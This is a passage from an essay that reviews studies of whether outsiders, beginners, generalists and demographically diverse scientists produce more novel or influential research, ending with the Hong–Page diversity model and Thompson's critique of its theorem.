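Suppose there are only two dimensions, physics and medicine, and the model gives "laser" the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), "photon" (0.8, 0.2) and "diabetes" (0.1, 0.9). For laser and photon, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the novelty, using natural logarithms, is 0.30. For laser and diabetes, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the novelty is 1.71. The same calculation works for cited journals.

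The model ranked a combination of keywords that scientists went on to publish above a random combination about 95% of the time or more in all three datasets. For combinations of journals, it did so 99% of the time in biomedicine, 88% in physics and 83% for patents.

Surprising papers were also more likely to be hits, which Shi and Evans define as the most cited 10% of each year's papers. In biomedicine, the papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways were hits, compared with 10% of all papers.

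They then looked at who wrote the surprising papers, using three measures:

- Career novelty is how unusual a mix of journals a scientist has published in.
- Team novelty is how unusual a mix the members' publication histories make together.
- Expedition novelty is the average distance between the members' backgrounds and the journal where the paper appears.

Two cardiologists who have published only in cardiology and then publish in a materials science journal would score low on career and team novelty and high on expedition novelty. In biomedicine, the chance of a hit rose gradually with career and team novelty, and faster with expedition novelty. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Papers with high expedition novelty were hits more often even when the careers and the team were conventional, and the pattern was even stronger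 in physics.

Shi and Evans's reasoning suggests why the audience would matter more than the mix of people on the team. Scientists in one field work with the same ideas, they argue, so they have probably considered most of the ways to combine them. A combination that crosses fields may never have occurred to anyone, because no single field discusses all its parts. This fits the division of labour that Duede and Evans describe between insiders and outsiders. An interdisciplinary team doesn't necessarily bring insiders and outsiders together, since it may write for readers who already know everything its members know.

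But the result could also arise because the data include only published papers, and reviewers may hold an outsider's paper to a higher standard. Suppose insiders and outsiders each submit 100 papers to a journal, and 10 in each group are potential hits. The reviewers accept 50 of the insiders' papers and 20 of the outsiders', including all the potential hits. Then 20% of the insiders' published papers and 50% of the outsiders' will be hits, although the two groups submitted equally good work.

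Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on the scepticism that novel work has to survive in peer review. Scientists seem to expect such scepticism too, since they cite journals close to the one they are publishing in far more heavily than distant ones. Inventors, who don't face peer review, cite near and distant sources about equally. Among patents, expedition novelty had no significant association with hits. Shi and Evans suggest that expeditions have become too common among inventors to be informative, but we should also see this result if peer review produces much of the effect. The 3.5 figure therefore applies only to outsiders' published papers, and an outsider deciding whether to try should expect worse odds. Even among these papers, about two in three were not hits (3.5 × 10% = 35% were).

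A hit paper also falls far short of a paradigm change. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had very surprising contents but less surprising contexts than average. Shi and Evans think prize committees undervalue work that crosses fields because each committee belongs to a single field. An equally plausible explanation is that fundamental discoveries mostly come from combining a field's own ingredients in a new way. Experts who recommended biomedical papers on a review website tended to label papers with surprising contents as new findings or drug targets, and papers with surprising contexts as controversial, as interesting hypotheses or as technical advances.

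### What happens to a field when its star dies

If reviewers and leading scientists keep outsiders out of a field, more outsiders should enter when a leader dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

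For each of these scientists, Azoulay and colleagues took the last-author papers from the final five years of the scientist's life. Life scientists reserve the last-author position for the head of a laboratory. They then used an algorithm from PubMed, the US index of medical papers, to find other papers on the same topics, and these made up a subfield. The algorithm relies on keywords and on words in titles and abstracts. It ignores citations and collaborations, which was important because these were among the things Azoulay and colleagues wanted to study.

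They compared the change in each subfield after its star died with the change in matched subfields whose eminent scientists did not die, because outsiders might have been arriving anyway. If outsiders' papers rose from 100 to 115 a year in the subfield that lost its star, and from 100 to 106 in the matched subfields, the estimated effect of the death would be 15 − 6 = 9 papers a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

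The causal interpretation holds only if the two groups of subfields would probably have developed in the same way without the death. This is plausible because the state of a subfield doesn't usually affect when its scientists die. A long illness might give rivals time to prepare, but 185 of the scientists died suddenly.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. A 2015 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. They were most surprised that the star's competitors within the subfield did not take over. The new papers came from scientists from other fields. These papers drew on a different scientific literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The newcomers often took up the field's mainstream questions with ideas from elsewhere, so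 they changed the field's approach to its questions more than the questions themselves.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders. The stars do not seem to have used their control of money or journals to keep people out. Most of the entry after a star's death was in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or journals. There is also suggestive evidence that fewer entered where the collaborators were a tight-knit group or had settled on a narrow set of techniques.

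This is the best causal evidence on outsiders so far, but it identifies how a death affects who enters a field. It doesn't show that being an outsider made anyone's papers better. The outsiders chose to enter, and those with the most promising ideas may have been the most eager to do so. Azoulay and colleagues also say they are studying normal science, and suggest that once a new paradigm appears, resisting it becomes too difficult. They warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as mathematics, where teams are tiny, or high-energy physics, where a few huge teams dominate.

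### First-time authors

Most of the people in those studies had already published in another field. Kuhn's remark also covered the young, and *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) comes closer to that group by studying authors with no earlier publications. It uses more than 28 million articles from 1971 to 2020 and classifies authors as beginners in the year they first publish, early-career for the next ten years and senior after that. A beginner in this sense isn't necessarily young or new to the field.

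Papers from teams with a larger share of beginners tended to rank higher on disruption, with a correlation of 0.11. The share of beginners therefore accounts for about 1.2% of the variation in disruption rank (0.11² ≈ 0.012). The correlation was almost exactly zero for the share of early-career authors and −0.07 for the share of senior authors.

The association appeared in all five decades and in all 146 disciplines with enough data. Kamal and Baten also sorted papers by the share of beginners, separately for each team size, and reported rank correlations of up to 1.0 between that share and average disruption. A rank correlation of 1.0 means only that average disruption rises with each increase in the share of beginners, even if each rise is tiny.

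The index may also exaggerate the difference. The data come from a newer version of SciSciNet, the database with the lost references. Where its records are poor, it may both inflate a paper's disruption score and fail to link the paper to its authors' earlier ones, which makes veterans look like beginners. Kamal and Baten also found that teams with more beginners cite less popular work. Later papers are less likely to cite such work, whatever their authors think of the new paper. This alone makes c in the formula smaller, which can raise a positive disruption score.

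A second measure, which doesn't depend on what later authors cite, partly addresses these worries. Teams with more beginners also cited more unusual combinations of journals, which fits the idea that people who have not yet absorbed a field's canon look more widely. Their papers received fewer citations overall, but among the most disruptive papers, those from teams made up mostly of beginners tended to be highly cited.

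Among teams with the same share of beginners, teams were more disruptive if the other members were early-career rather than senior, or if they had written disruptive papers before. The disruption may therefore not be due to the beginners alone.

### Generalists and specialists

Someone who has worked in many fields may combine ideas the way outsiders and newcomers do, despite being neither in those fields. In the conference paper *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues compared teams of generalists with teams of specialists. They sorted articles into 292 research fields and classed scientists as specialists if at least half of their first-authored papers fell in one field, and as generalists otherwise. By this definition, generalists fell from about 49% of scientists in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s.

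The comparison covers about 3.2 million papers, all by teams that worked across several fields. Some were teams of generalists, whose members each knew several fields, and others were teams of specialists, whose members each knew a different one. Teams of generalists were 31% more likely to produce a paper in the top 5% for disruption, after controlling for team size, year of publication and the members' average career age. If a team of specialists had a 5% chance, a similar team of generalists would have about a 6.5% chance.

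Teams that spanned more fields combined sources in more unusual ways but were less disruptive. This was true of both teams of generalists and teams of specialists, and the generalists' advantage in making unusual combinations grew with the number of fields. An organisation that hires one specialist from each of six disciplines may get unusual combinations without getting work that replaces what came before.

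Risha and colleagues left out teams that mixed generalists with specialists, which makes the comparison cleaner but excludes an arrangement that many organisations would choose. The controls they list also don't include field, although disruption scores and citation habits vary by field. A scientist who spends a whole career on one topic that spans three of the 292 categories will look like a generalist, so some of the 31% could come from working on such topics.

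### What successful outsiders do

Publication data can show that an outsider wrote a good paper but not how they did it, which is easier to study in contests. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani's study of the contest site InnoCentive found that solvers from distant fields had an advantage. Oguz Ali Acar and Jan van den Ende later asked 230 of the site's solvers how they had worked, then checked who had submitted a winning solution.

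According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Creative Power of 'Outsiders'*, solvers who already knew the field did better when they drew on a wide variety of sources, while outsiders did better when they concentrated hard on the field the problem came from. The solvers reported their own habits in a short survey, so winners may have overestimated their effort more than losers did. Still, the successful outsiders seem to have learned what specialists know while keeping what they already knew, which doesn't fit the idea that outsiders succeed by staying ignorant of the field.

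### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues found that across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply the further researchers moved from their earlier work. They measured that distance by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the researcher cited before. They found this penalty almost everywhere they looked, and it has grown over the past five decades.

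Work by researchers who moved further was also less likely to be published. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hill and colleagues found support for the explanation that researchers who move leave their expertise, reputation and professional contacts behind in their old community. Scientists tend to avoid large moves, even when funders offer substantial grants for work on a new topic.

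If the penalty for changing fields came only from losing reputation and contacts, people who changed before they had any would not face it. Xiang and colleagues tested this with all 171,347 PhD applications to a large public US research university between 2013 and 2023. They compared the subject of each applicant's last degree with that of the doctoral programme, using published estimates of how different the two subjects' research abstracts are. In 38.5% of applications, the two subjects were different.

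Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower undergraduate grades. An average-sized change of subject still lowered the chance of admission from 15.0% to about 14.2% after allowing for grades, test scores, university rank, demographic characteristics and the programme's selectivity that year. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have the same effect. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty, though this estimate was not statistically significant on the study's main measure.

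Once enrolled, students who had changed subject by the average amount graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19%, so the true difference could be trivial or quite large. These students published about as much as their classmates and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort for publications or citations, except for a marginal result for publications on the crudest of three measures.

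If the admissions committees had rejected too many of these applicants, the ones who got in would have had to meet a higher standard than their classmates, and we might expect them to do better afterwards. They did no better, and they took longer to graduate. This is some evidence that the committees were not badly wrong on average, but it comes from one university, and we can learn little from it about an applicant with an unusually good idea.

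### A lower average with more extreme successes

A group can have worse results on average and still produce more of the very best work, if its results vary more. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier studies of biomedical research, interdisciplinary research and patenting in which work across boundaries had this pattern. Here is an invented example with 100 papers by insiders and 100 by outsiders.

| Citations per paper | Insiders' papers | Outsiders' papers |
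|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 19 | 5 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 |
| Average citations | 24.5 | 20.0 |

The outsiders' papers average fewer citations than the insiders', and their typical paper gets 5 instead of 20. But outsiders wrote five of the six papers with 200 citations. A funder who wants reliable results would do better funding the insiders. Funding the outsiders makes sense for someone who cares only about the rare 200-citation paper and expects most of the projects to get few citations.

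The table also shows that the answer depends on how we define success. If a hit is a paper with at least 50 citations, 20% of insiders' papers are hits and only 10% of outsiders'. If the threshold is 200 citations, 1% of insiders' papers are hits and 5% of outsiders'. Xiang and colleagues looked at the top fifth of PhD students, so they could have missed an advantage that appears only in the top 1%. With a few thousand enrolled students, there are too few such cases to say much about them, and paradigm changes are much rarer still.

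So the averages in the pivot studies don't rule out an advantage for outsiders at the extreme. But greater variation can't fully explain why the two large studies disagree. Hill and colleagues found that the share of papers ranking among the most cited in their field and year also fell with distance, whereas Shi and Evans found that it rose, using a broadly similar cut-off.

The more likely explanation is that the two studies measured different distances. Shi and Evans measured how far the authors' backgrounds were from the readers they wrote for, while Hill and colleagues measured how far a new paper was from its author's own earlier sources. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal but uses the methods and literature she has always used has moved far by Shi and Evans's measure but hardly at all by Hill's. If she drops physics and works on a biological problem with biological methods,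 she has moved far by both. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits the historical cases, where outsiders did well mostly because they brought a useful tool. It also fits the InnoCentive solvers, who learned about a new field without giving up their old one.

A statistician recruited from outside a field to apply statistics to its problems may be very useful. If the job instead requires her to become a junior member of the field, she gives up most of her advantage and competes with people who started earlier.

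### Who moves, and what they work on

Researchers usually choose whether to change fields. Some leave because their old work is going badly, which would make outsiders look worse than they are. Others move because they have a good idea about another field's problem, which would make outsiders look better. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by studying unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into a new one. The penalties for moving were still substantial, so the departure of struggling researchers can't fully explain them.

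Experiments avoid the problem by assigning tasks instead of letting people choose them. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Franke and colleagues asked carpenters, roofers and inline skaters to improve safety equipment for their own activity and for the others'. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other activities than for its own. This supports a causal effect of distance on novelty, because the same groups did both tasks. But novel ideas aren't necessarily good ones, and designing safety equipment requires far less specialised knowledge than most research.

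Demographic differences can also look like an effect of changing fields. In the data of Xiang and colleagues, people who moved to more distant subjects were more likely to be women or from under-represented minorities, and others may discount work by these groups whatever their training. The penalty in admissions remained after Xiang and colleagues controlled for sex, minority status and citizenship, but a citation study without such controls could overestimate the penalty for changing fields.

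Comparisons by career stage have a different selection problem. Beginners include nearly everyone who publishes, even the many who never publish again, while senior authors are the people who stayed. The beginners and seniors in Kamal and Baten's data therefore differ in more than career stage. If the people who stay are better at writing papers that get cited in their field, this alone could explain some of the beginners' lower citations, and perhaps some of their higher disruption.

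The kind of project could also matter. A large clinical trial needs experienced investigators and builds on earlier trials, so we would expect it to have few beginners and a low disruption score, even if neither causes the other. Kamal and Baten compared teams of the same size in the same discipline, which removes only some of the differences between projects. Their finding about co-authors suggests that laboratories already doing unconventional work may attract or accept more students. The laboratory's habits would then explain both the beginners and the disruption, and adding a first-time author to a conventional group would do little to make its work more disruptive.

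## Do gender, ethnicity and nationality change what gets discovered?

People who lead different lives may notice different problems, which is the usual reason for expecting gender, ethnicity or nationality to affect what scientists discover. There is good evidence that bringing women into universities changes which questions researchers study. The evidence on novelty is mixed, and the average link between a team's demographic diversity and its performance is close to zero.

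### Who first connects two ideas?

*The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 1.2 million doctoral theses from US universities, covering roughly 86% of the doctorates awarded there between 1977 and 2015. It examined which students connected ideas that nobody had connected before, and whether later students used those connections.

The researchers worked from thesis abstracts. They used a statistical model to sort the vocabulary into 500 topics, then kept as concepts the terms that were both common within a topic and distinctive of it, which excluded words such as "thus". They then found the first thesis to mention each pair of concepts together and counted the pair as a new link unless it could easily have come together by chance. Lilian Bruch's thesis, for example, was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys".

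To measure uptake, they counted how often later theses used a thesis's new links and divided by the number of new links. If a thesis introduces four new links and later theses use one of them twice and the others never, uptake is 2/4 = 0.5. About half of all new links never appeared in another thesis.

The median abstract had 57 concepts, which form 1,596 pairs (57 × 56 / 2). The median thesis introduced four new links, or about one for every 400 pairs. A new link is therefore far smaller than a paradigm change, and most new links probably came from normal science.

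Hofstra and colleagues compared students from the same university, discipline and graduation year. Women introduced more new links between concepts than men did, and nonwhite students introduced more than white students did. Students also introduced more when fewer people in their discipline shared their gender or race. But later theses used the links introduced by women and nonwhite students less often.

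Students with more new links were more likely to become professors who supervised doctorates, but new links helped students of a discipline's minority gender less than those of the majority. The minority were about 3.5% less likely than the majority to become such professors at the median number of new links, and 9.5% less likely at two standard deviations above it.

Hofstra and colleagues conclude that other scholars discount the contributions of under-represented groups. The uptake figures are weak evidence for this, because a student can write about HIV in monkeys without having heard of Lilian Bruch. Uptake also depends on how many people work on a topic. A new link has more chances to be reused in a topic with 500 theses a year than in one with 50, so women's links would get less uptake if women chose less crowded topics within their disciplines.

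Part of the gap arises because women's links joined concepts from slightly more distant areas than men's did, on average. Later theses used links between distant areas, such as one between "genetic algorithm" and "HIV-1", much less than links between closer ones.

The career results are better evidence of discounting, since they compare people whose theses had similar novelty and uptake. But novelty and uptake are crude measures of how good a thesis is, and some of the people who didn't become professors may not have wanted to.

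### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

The thesis records didn't include gender or ethnicity, so Hofstra and colleagues inferred them by matching first names to Social Security data and surnames to the census. They set their cut-offs using 20,264 scholars at a private university that had recorded both.

This method will misclassify some black Americans as white, for example, because many have surnames that are also common among white Americans. If such mistakes are unrelated to how novel a thesis is, they make the groups look more alike than they are, so they are unlikely to have created the difference.

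The categories are a bigger problem. "Nonwhite" combines Asian students, many of whom came from abroad to study, with Hispanic, African American and Native American students. A difference between white and nonwhite students could therefore come from ethnicity, nationality or schooling in another country.

Hofstra and colleagues also note that names may capture how others see a person better than how the person identifies. Names are fine for studying whether readers discount a researcher's work, but less suitable for studying whether her life gave her different ideas.

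### Are women's ideas more novel?

*The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used the same thesis database and got the opposite result for gender. It found that women's theses were less novel than men's among 279,424 US biomedical theses from 1980 to 2016. The gap was wider at less prestigious universities and narrower among the most novel theses.

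The two studies covered different fields and measured different things. Liu and colleagues picked out biomedical terms, used a language model trained on 29 million articles to judge how closely related they were, and calculated what share of a thesis's pairs were unusual. Hofstra's team had counted new pairs. Suppose one abstract has 10 new pairs out of 1,000 and another has 8 out of 400. The first has more new pairs, but new pairs make up a larger share of the second (2% compared to 1%).

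In *The Innovation Recognition Paradox*, Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues (2026) found that whether men's or women's papers are more novel also depends on where one looks for novelty. They scored 261,452 papers by single authors in the US using Shi and Evans's approach, which measures how surprising a paper's combinations of keywords and of cited journals were when it came out. Women's papers scored higher on cited journals and men's on keywords, and the difference in cited journals was about five times as large. The pattern was the same but weaker in papers with several authors.

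Biliotti and colleagues argue that science undervalues the boundary-crossing work that women tend to do. Their results only partly support this. Women's papers appeared in lower-ranked journals than equally surprising papers by men, though the gap narrowed for the most surprising papers. But the gap was almost the same whether they measured surprise by sources or by keywords, and papers with more surprising sources didn't appear in lower-ranked journals overall.

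They also measured whether a paper keeps getting credit from the papers that cite its citers. This credit fell more steeply with surprising sources than with surprising keywords, which suggests that boundary-crossing work loses credit. But women got significantly less of this credit than men only when comparing papers with equally surprising keywords.

So there is no general answer to whether women's research is more novel than men's. Both later studies are about gender, so they don't show whether Hofstra's result for ethnicity would also change with the measure.

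### Which questions get studied?

The evidence is more consistent for what people study than for how novel their work is. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, examined US biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference persisted over decades and across research areas.

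Koning explained in The Conversation that the researchers ran the opening text of 441,504 patents through National Library of Medicine software that classifies what a document is about, including whether it concerns women or men. Besides choosing different diseases, women inventors were more likely, according to McGill University's *Patently harmful*, to see how treatments for conditions that affect both sexes, such as heart attacks and diabetes, could work better for women, and to test whether an invention affected the sexes differently.

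This is a correlation. Women may invent more for women because of their own experience, but companies that work on women's health may also hire more women, or assign women to those projects. In either of the last two cases, adding a woman to a cardiology laboratory wouldn't necessarily change what it studied.

A natural experiment at US universities comes closer to isolating cause and effect. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male universities with active research in relevant fields began to admit women. *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* (Truffa and Wong, 2025) found that admitting women raised the number of papers on gender-related topics by 44%. Most of the additional papers were about women or about differences between the sexes.

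Truffa and Wong used difference-in-differences, which Azoulay and colleagues applied to the deaths of star scientists. They compared how research changed at universities that had just admitted women with how it changed at those that had not yet. The comparison would be misleading if universities admitted women because their faculty had become interested in gender. Truffa and Wong explain in their 2024 working paper that historians mostly attribute the decision to money, because all-male universities were losing applicants. The increase in research on gender was also concentrated at universities where female enrolment rose most.

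Most of the increase in gender-related papers after universities admitted women came from men. Researchers who were already at these universities, nearly all of them men, published 57% more gender-related papers a year afterwards. The universities also hired more women, but the change in the faculty's gender accounts for only 6% of the increase.

Truffa and Wong found three likely reasons. Course catalogues list more courses on gender after the change, so teaching women may have given professors new questions. In psychology, where researchers often use undergraduates as experimental subjects, the increase was concentrated in experiments. Men also wrote more papers with female colleagues.

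This is the best causal evidence that gender affects the direction of research, but it concerns the people around the researchers more than the researchers themselves. It also shows only that topics changed, which can happen without new theories or methods.

The strongest evidence on nationality comes from the expulsion of Jewish scientists from Nazi Germany. The government began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, and many chemists went to the United States. Chemistry is a good field for studying the effect because chemists patent much of what they invent, whereas physicists' wartime work was often secret.

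In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared patenting by US inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing in America, so Moser and colleagues also looked at the fields where dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with an American career in mind. This confirmed a substantial increase.

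The result is causal if the dismissed chemists' old fields would otherwise have grown in America as the other German chemists' fields did. Moser and colleagues also found that the émigrés attracted new American researchers to their fields, rather than making inventors already working in those fields more productive.

The émigrés' Jewish identity explains why they had to leave Germany, but nothing in the study suggests that it explains their chemistry. They brought knowledge that few Americans had. If non-Jewish German chemists with the same skills had emigrated, we would expect much the same effect.

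Mixing nationalities doesn't reliably make research more novel, either. According to *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, growing evidence suggests that international teams get many citations but tend to do less novel work, possibly because communication is harder and they settle on safer projects.

### The women who changed primatology

The study of monkeys and apes is the most famous case of women changing a science. In the early 1960s, the anthropologists Sherwood Washburn and Irven DeVore wrote that dominant males held baboon troops together on the African savanna. Thelma Rowell then watched baboons in a Ugandan forest and saw little sign of a male hierarchy. Males moved between troops, females stayed, and older females often determined where the troop went.

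Part of the problem was how people observed animals. An observer who writes down whatever catches her eye will record many fights between large males and little of what females do. In 1974, Jeanne Altmann, who had studied mathematics, recommended watching one animal at a time, chosen in advance, for a fixed period. This lets observers give females as much attention as males. It became a standard method in the field, and it works equally well whatever the observer's gender.

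Sarah Hrdy, who studied langur monkeys in India in the 1970s, asked what females gained from mating with several males. Male langurs sometimes kill infants, and she argued that a male is less likely to attack an infant that might be his own. Earlier accounts had mostly tried to explain competition between males.

These researchers changed the field's questions, one of its main methods and its view of how primate societies work, which is closer to a paradigm change than anything in the patent or thesis data. But primatology was also changing in other ways as women entered it. Biologists, many of them men, were developing theories of how natural selection acts on individuals, and these gave everyone in the field a reason to study female behavior. Field sites had also run long enough for observers to follow families over many years.

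Japanese primatologists are the best test of how much gender mattered. In the 1950s, Shunzo Kawamura and other men in Japan were already identifying individual macaques, following them for years and reporting that a daughter's rank depends on her mother's. So men could also notice that females matter. But these men worked in a different national tradition, and Western researchers were slow to adopt their methods.

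Ornithologists long thought of song as something male birds do to attract females. *Facing Racism and Sexism in Science by Fighting Against Social Implicit Bias* credits women researchers with showing that females of many species sing too, and that females probably already sang in the common ancestor of today's songbirds. But where researchers looked may have mattered as much as who they were, because females sing less in Europe and North America, where most ornithologists worked, than in the tropics and Australasia.

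### Longino on shared assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino gives the most careful argument for why cases like these might be more than coincidence. *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) starts from the premise that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. For example, chipped stones from an early human site don't settle whether hunting by men or gathering by women drove human evolution. Someone who assumes it was hunting will see the stones as hunting tools, while someone who assumes it was gathering will see tools for digging up and preparing plants.

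If everyone in a scientific community makes the same assumption, nobody is likely to question it, and careful experiments won't expose it because the assumption affects how people interpret the results. Longino concludes that objectivity is a property of communities more than of individuals, and that it depends on criticism from people with different points of view.

She also argues that having such people in the community is not enough. The community needs places to publish criticism, members who change their minds in response to it, some shared standards for judging it, and a rough equality of intellectual authority, so that a critic's status doesn't decide whether anyone listens. If Hofstra and colleagues are right that scholars discount the work of under-represented groups, universities could admit more people from these groups and still not give them equal intellectual authority.

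Longino's argument is about assumptions, and people of different genders or nationalities may share the relevant ones, especially after years of the same training. She doesn't claim that women reason differently from men or that disadvantaged people see more clearly. Her argument supports demographic variety only where it comes with different assumptions. Such differences seem likely in ideas about what females do, and much less likely in ideas about, say, the structure of crystals.

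### Do diverse teams perform better?

If different points of view were generally useful, diverse teams should perform better on average. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They searched in 13 languages and registered their main methods in advance. All three kinds of diversity correlated positively with performance, but each correlation was far below 0.1, which they had set in advance as the smallest that would matter.

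| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Correlation with performance | Using only objective measures of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Cognitive | Level of education, subject of degree | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Job-related | Time in the job, function | 0.042 | 0.025 |

These correlations are small. If diversity and performance are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.014 means that the more demographically diverse of two randomly chosen teams will perform better about 50.4% of the time. For job-related diversity, the figure is 51.3%.

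Results vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the correlation between demographic diversity and performance is between −0.18 and 0.21 in 80% of cases, so more diverse teams tend to perform noticeably worse in some settings and noticeably better in others. They could explain little of this variation, partly because few of the original studies described how the teams worked.

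Diversity of all kinds combined was more strongly linked to performance in research and development teams (0.058) than in other teams (0.020), mostly because of job-related diversity. The overall link was also stronger for creative work, as were the links for job-related and cognitive diversity. Demographic diversity was not more strongly linked to performance in either case.

The ranking of the three kinds of diversity is less reliable than it looks. Job-related diversity looks best mainly where people rated the teams' performance subjectively. On objective measures, it does no better than demographic diversity. The figure for demographic diversity may also be too high, because Wallrich and colleagues estimate, with large uncertainty, that only about a third of the expected significantly negative results had been reported.

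Nearly half of the studies were about management teams, and only 9% of the demographic results concerned race or ethnicity. The "cognitive" category mostly covers education, which is weak evidence of whether people represent problems or search for solutions differently. And if a mixed team chooses a different question and answers it as well as another team would have, a study of performance won't detect the change.

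### Is identity a poor proxy for expertise?

Some critics think demographic background is irrelevant to science. The National Association of Scholars' *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science* suggests that Hofstra and colleagues may have shown the opposite of the benefits they claim for diversity.

The strongest form of the objection accepts that researchers benefit from differences, but holds that the useful differences are in what people know and can do, and that gender and ethnicity are bad ways to find them. A result is true or false regardless of who finds it. A laboratory that lacks a statistician should look for one. Candidates can describe their skills and interests, and an employer can read their work, so the employer doesn't need to guess from a group average.

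The patent data show how weak such a guess would be. Suppose 10% of patents by all-male teams focus on women's health. All-female teams are 35% more likely to have this focus, so only 13.5% of their patents would. An employer who wants research on women's health would do far better to hire someone who already does it, of either gender. The case of the émigré chemists, who mattered for their expertise, also supports the objection, as do the cases of the outsiders in earlier sections who succeeded by bringing a tool.

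I think this is right about most individual hires, but demographic background could still matter across a whole field. An employer can learn almost nothing about one candidate from a difference of 3.5 percentage points. If 4,000 out of 10,000 patents came from all-female teams instead of all-male ones, though, there would be 140 more patents on women's health, assuming the difference comes from who the inventors are.

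The objection also works best when people already know what they are missing. A laboratory that knows it needs statistics can advertise for a statistician. The all-male universities were not looking for someone to point out that their psychologists were studying only men. Their professors had the skills to do research on women before women arrived, but they did much more of it afterwards. Hiring staff for expertise in the questions the universities already valued would probably not have produced that change.

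But the same evidence counts against treating researchers' identity as what matters. Most of the new research came from men whose gender and training stayed the same while the people they taught, studied and worked with changed. An organisation that can't easily change its staff might therefore get some of the same benefit by putting its researchers in regular contact with the people their work affects.

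## Why would a mixed group solve problems better, and when would it not?

On average, diverse teams perform about as well as others, but they do noticeably better in some settings and worse in others. Formal models can help explain why, because a modeller can change one condition at a time. In most of them, variety helps when a good searcher working alone would get stuck, and adds little when the problem is easy. But the agents in these models differ in how they search or what they believe, and people from different backgrounds may not differ in the same ways.

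### Two searchers on a ring

The best-known model comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Its possible solutions lie on a ring, and each has a value. Each agent searches the ring with its own short list of step sizes. It tries each step size in turn, moves ahead that many places if the value there is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. The value where it stops may be far below the highest on the ring. In a group, each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no member can improve the solution.

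Suppose six places form a ring, with place 1 following place 6, and their values in order are 10, 40, 20, 60, 30 and 100. One agent always looks one place ahead, and the other always looks two.

| Starting place | One-step agent alone | Two-step agent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (value 10) | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 (value 40) | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 (value 20) | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 (value 60) | 60 | 100 | 100 |
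| 5 (value 30) | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 6 (value 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 66.7 | 65.0 | 100 |

From place 1, the one-step agent moves to place 2 and gets stuck, because place 3 is worse. A second copy would also look at place 3 and stay put. The two-step agent can move from place 2 to place 4 and then to place 6. So two copies of the best agent average 66.7, while the best agent and a slightly worse one reach 100 from every starting place.

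This depends on the values. If they rose steadily around the ring, say 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100, the one-step agent would reach 100 from any starting place, and no partner could improve on it.

In Hong and Page's simulation, which used a ring of 2,000 places with random values, groups of randomly chosen agents beat groups of the agents with the highest individual scores. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, using groups of nine agents who could each move in three different step sizes of up to 12 places. The random groups averaged 94.8 out of 100, compared with 92.5 for the groups of top scorers, and won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

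### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also published a theorem, and Page later wrote that "diversity trumps ability" is as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The theorem assumes the following:

- No agent ever makes a solution worse, and using the same agent twice in a row achieves no more than using it once.
- Every agent fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting place.
- At every place except the best one, at least one agent in the pool can move.
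- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem also needs every solution to have a different value. Otherwise an agent can move between equally good solutions. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* she gives an example with four solutions in which three agents together do no better than the best of them alone.

The theorem is that, given these assumptions, a random group will outperform an equally large group of the best agents if we draw enough agents at random. The draw allows repeats, so a group can contain many copies of one agent.

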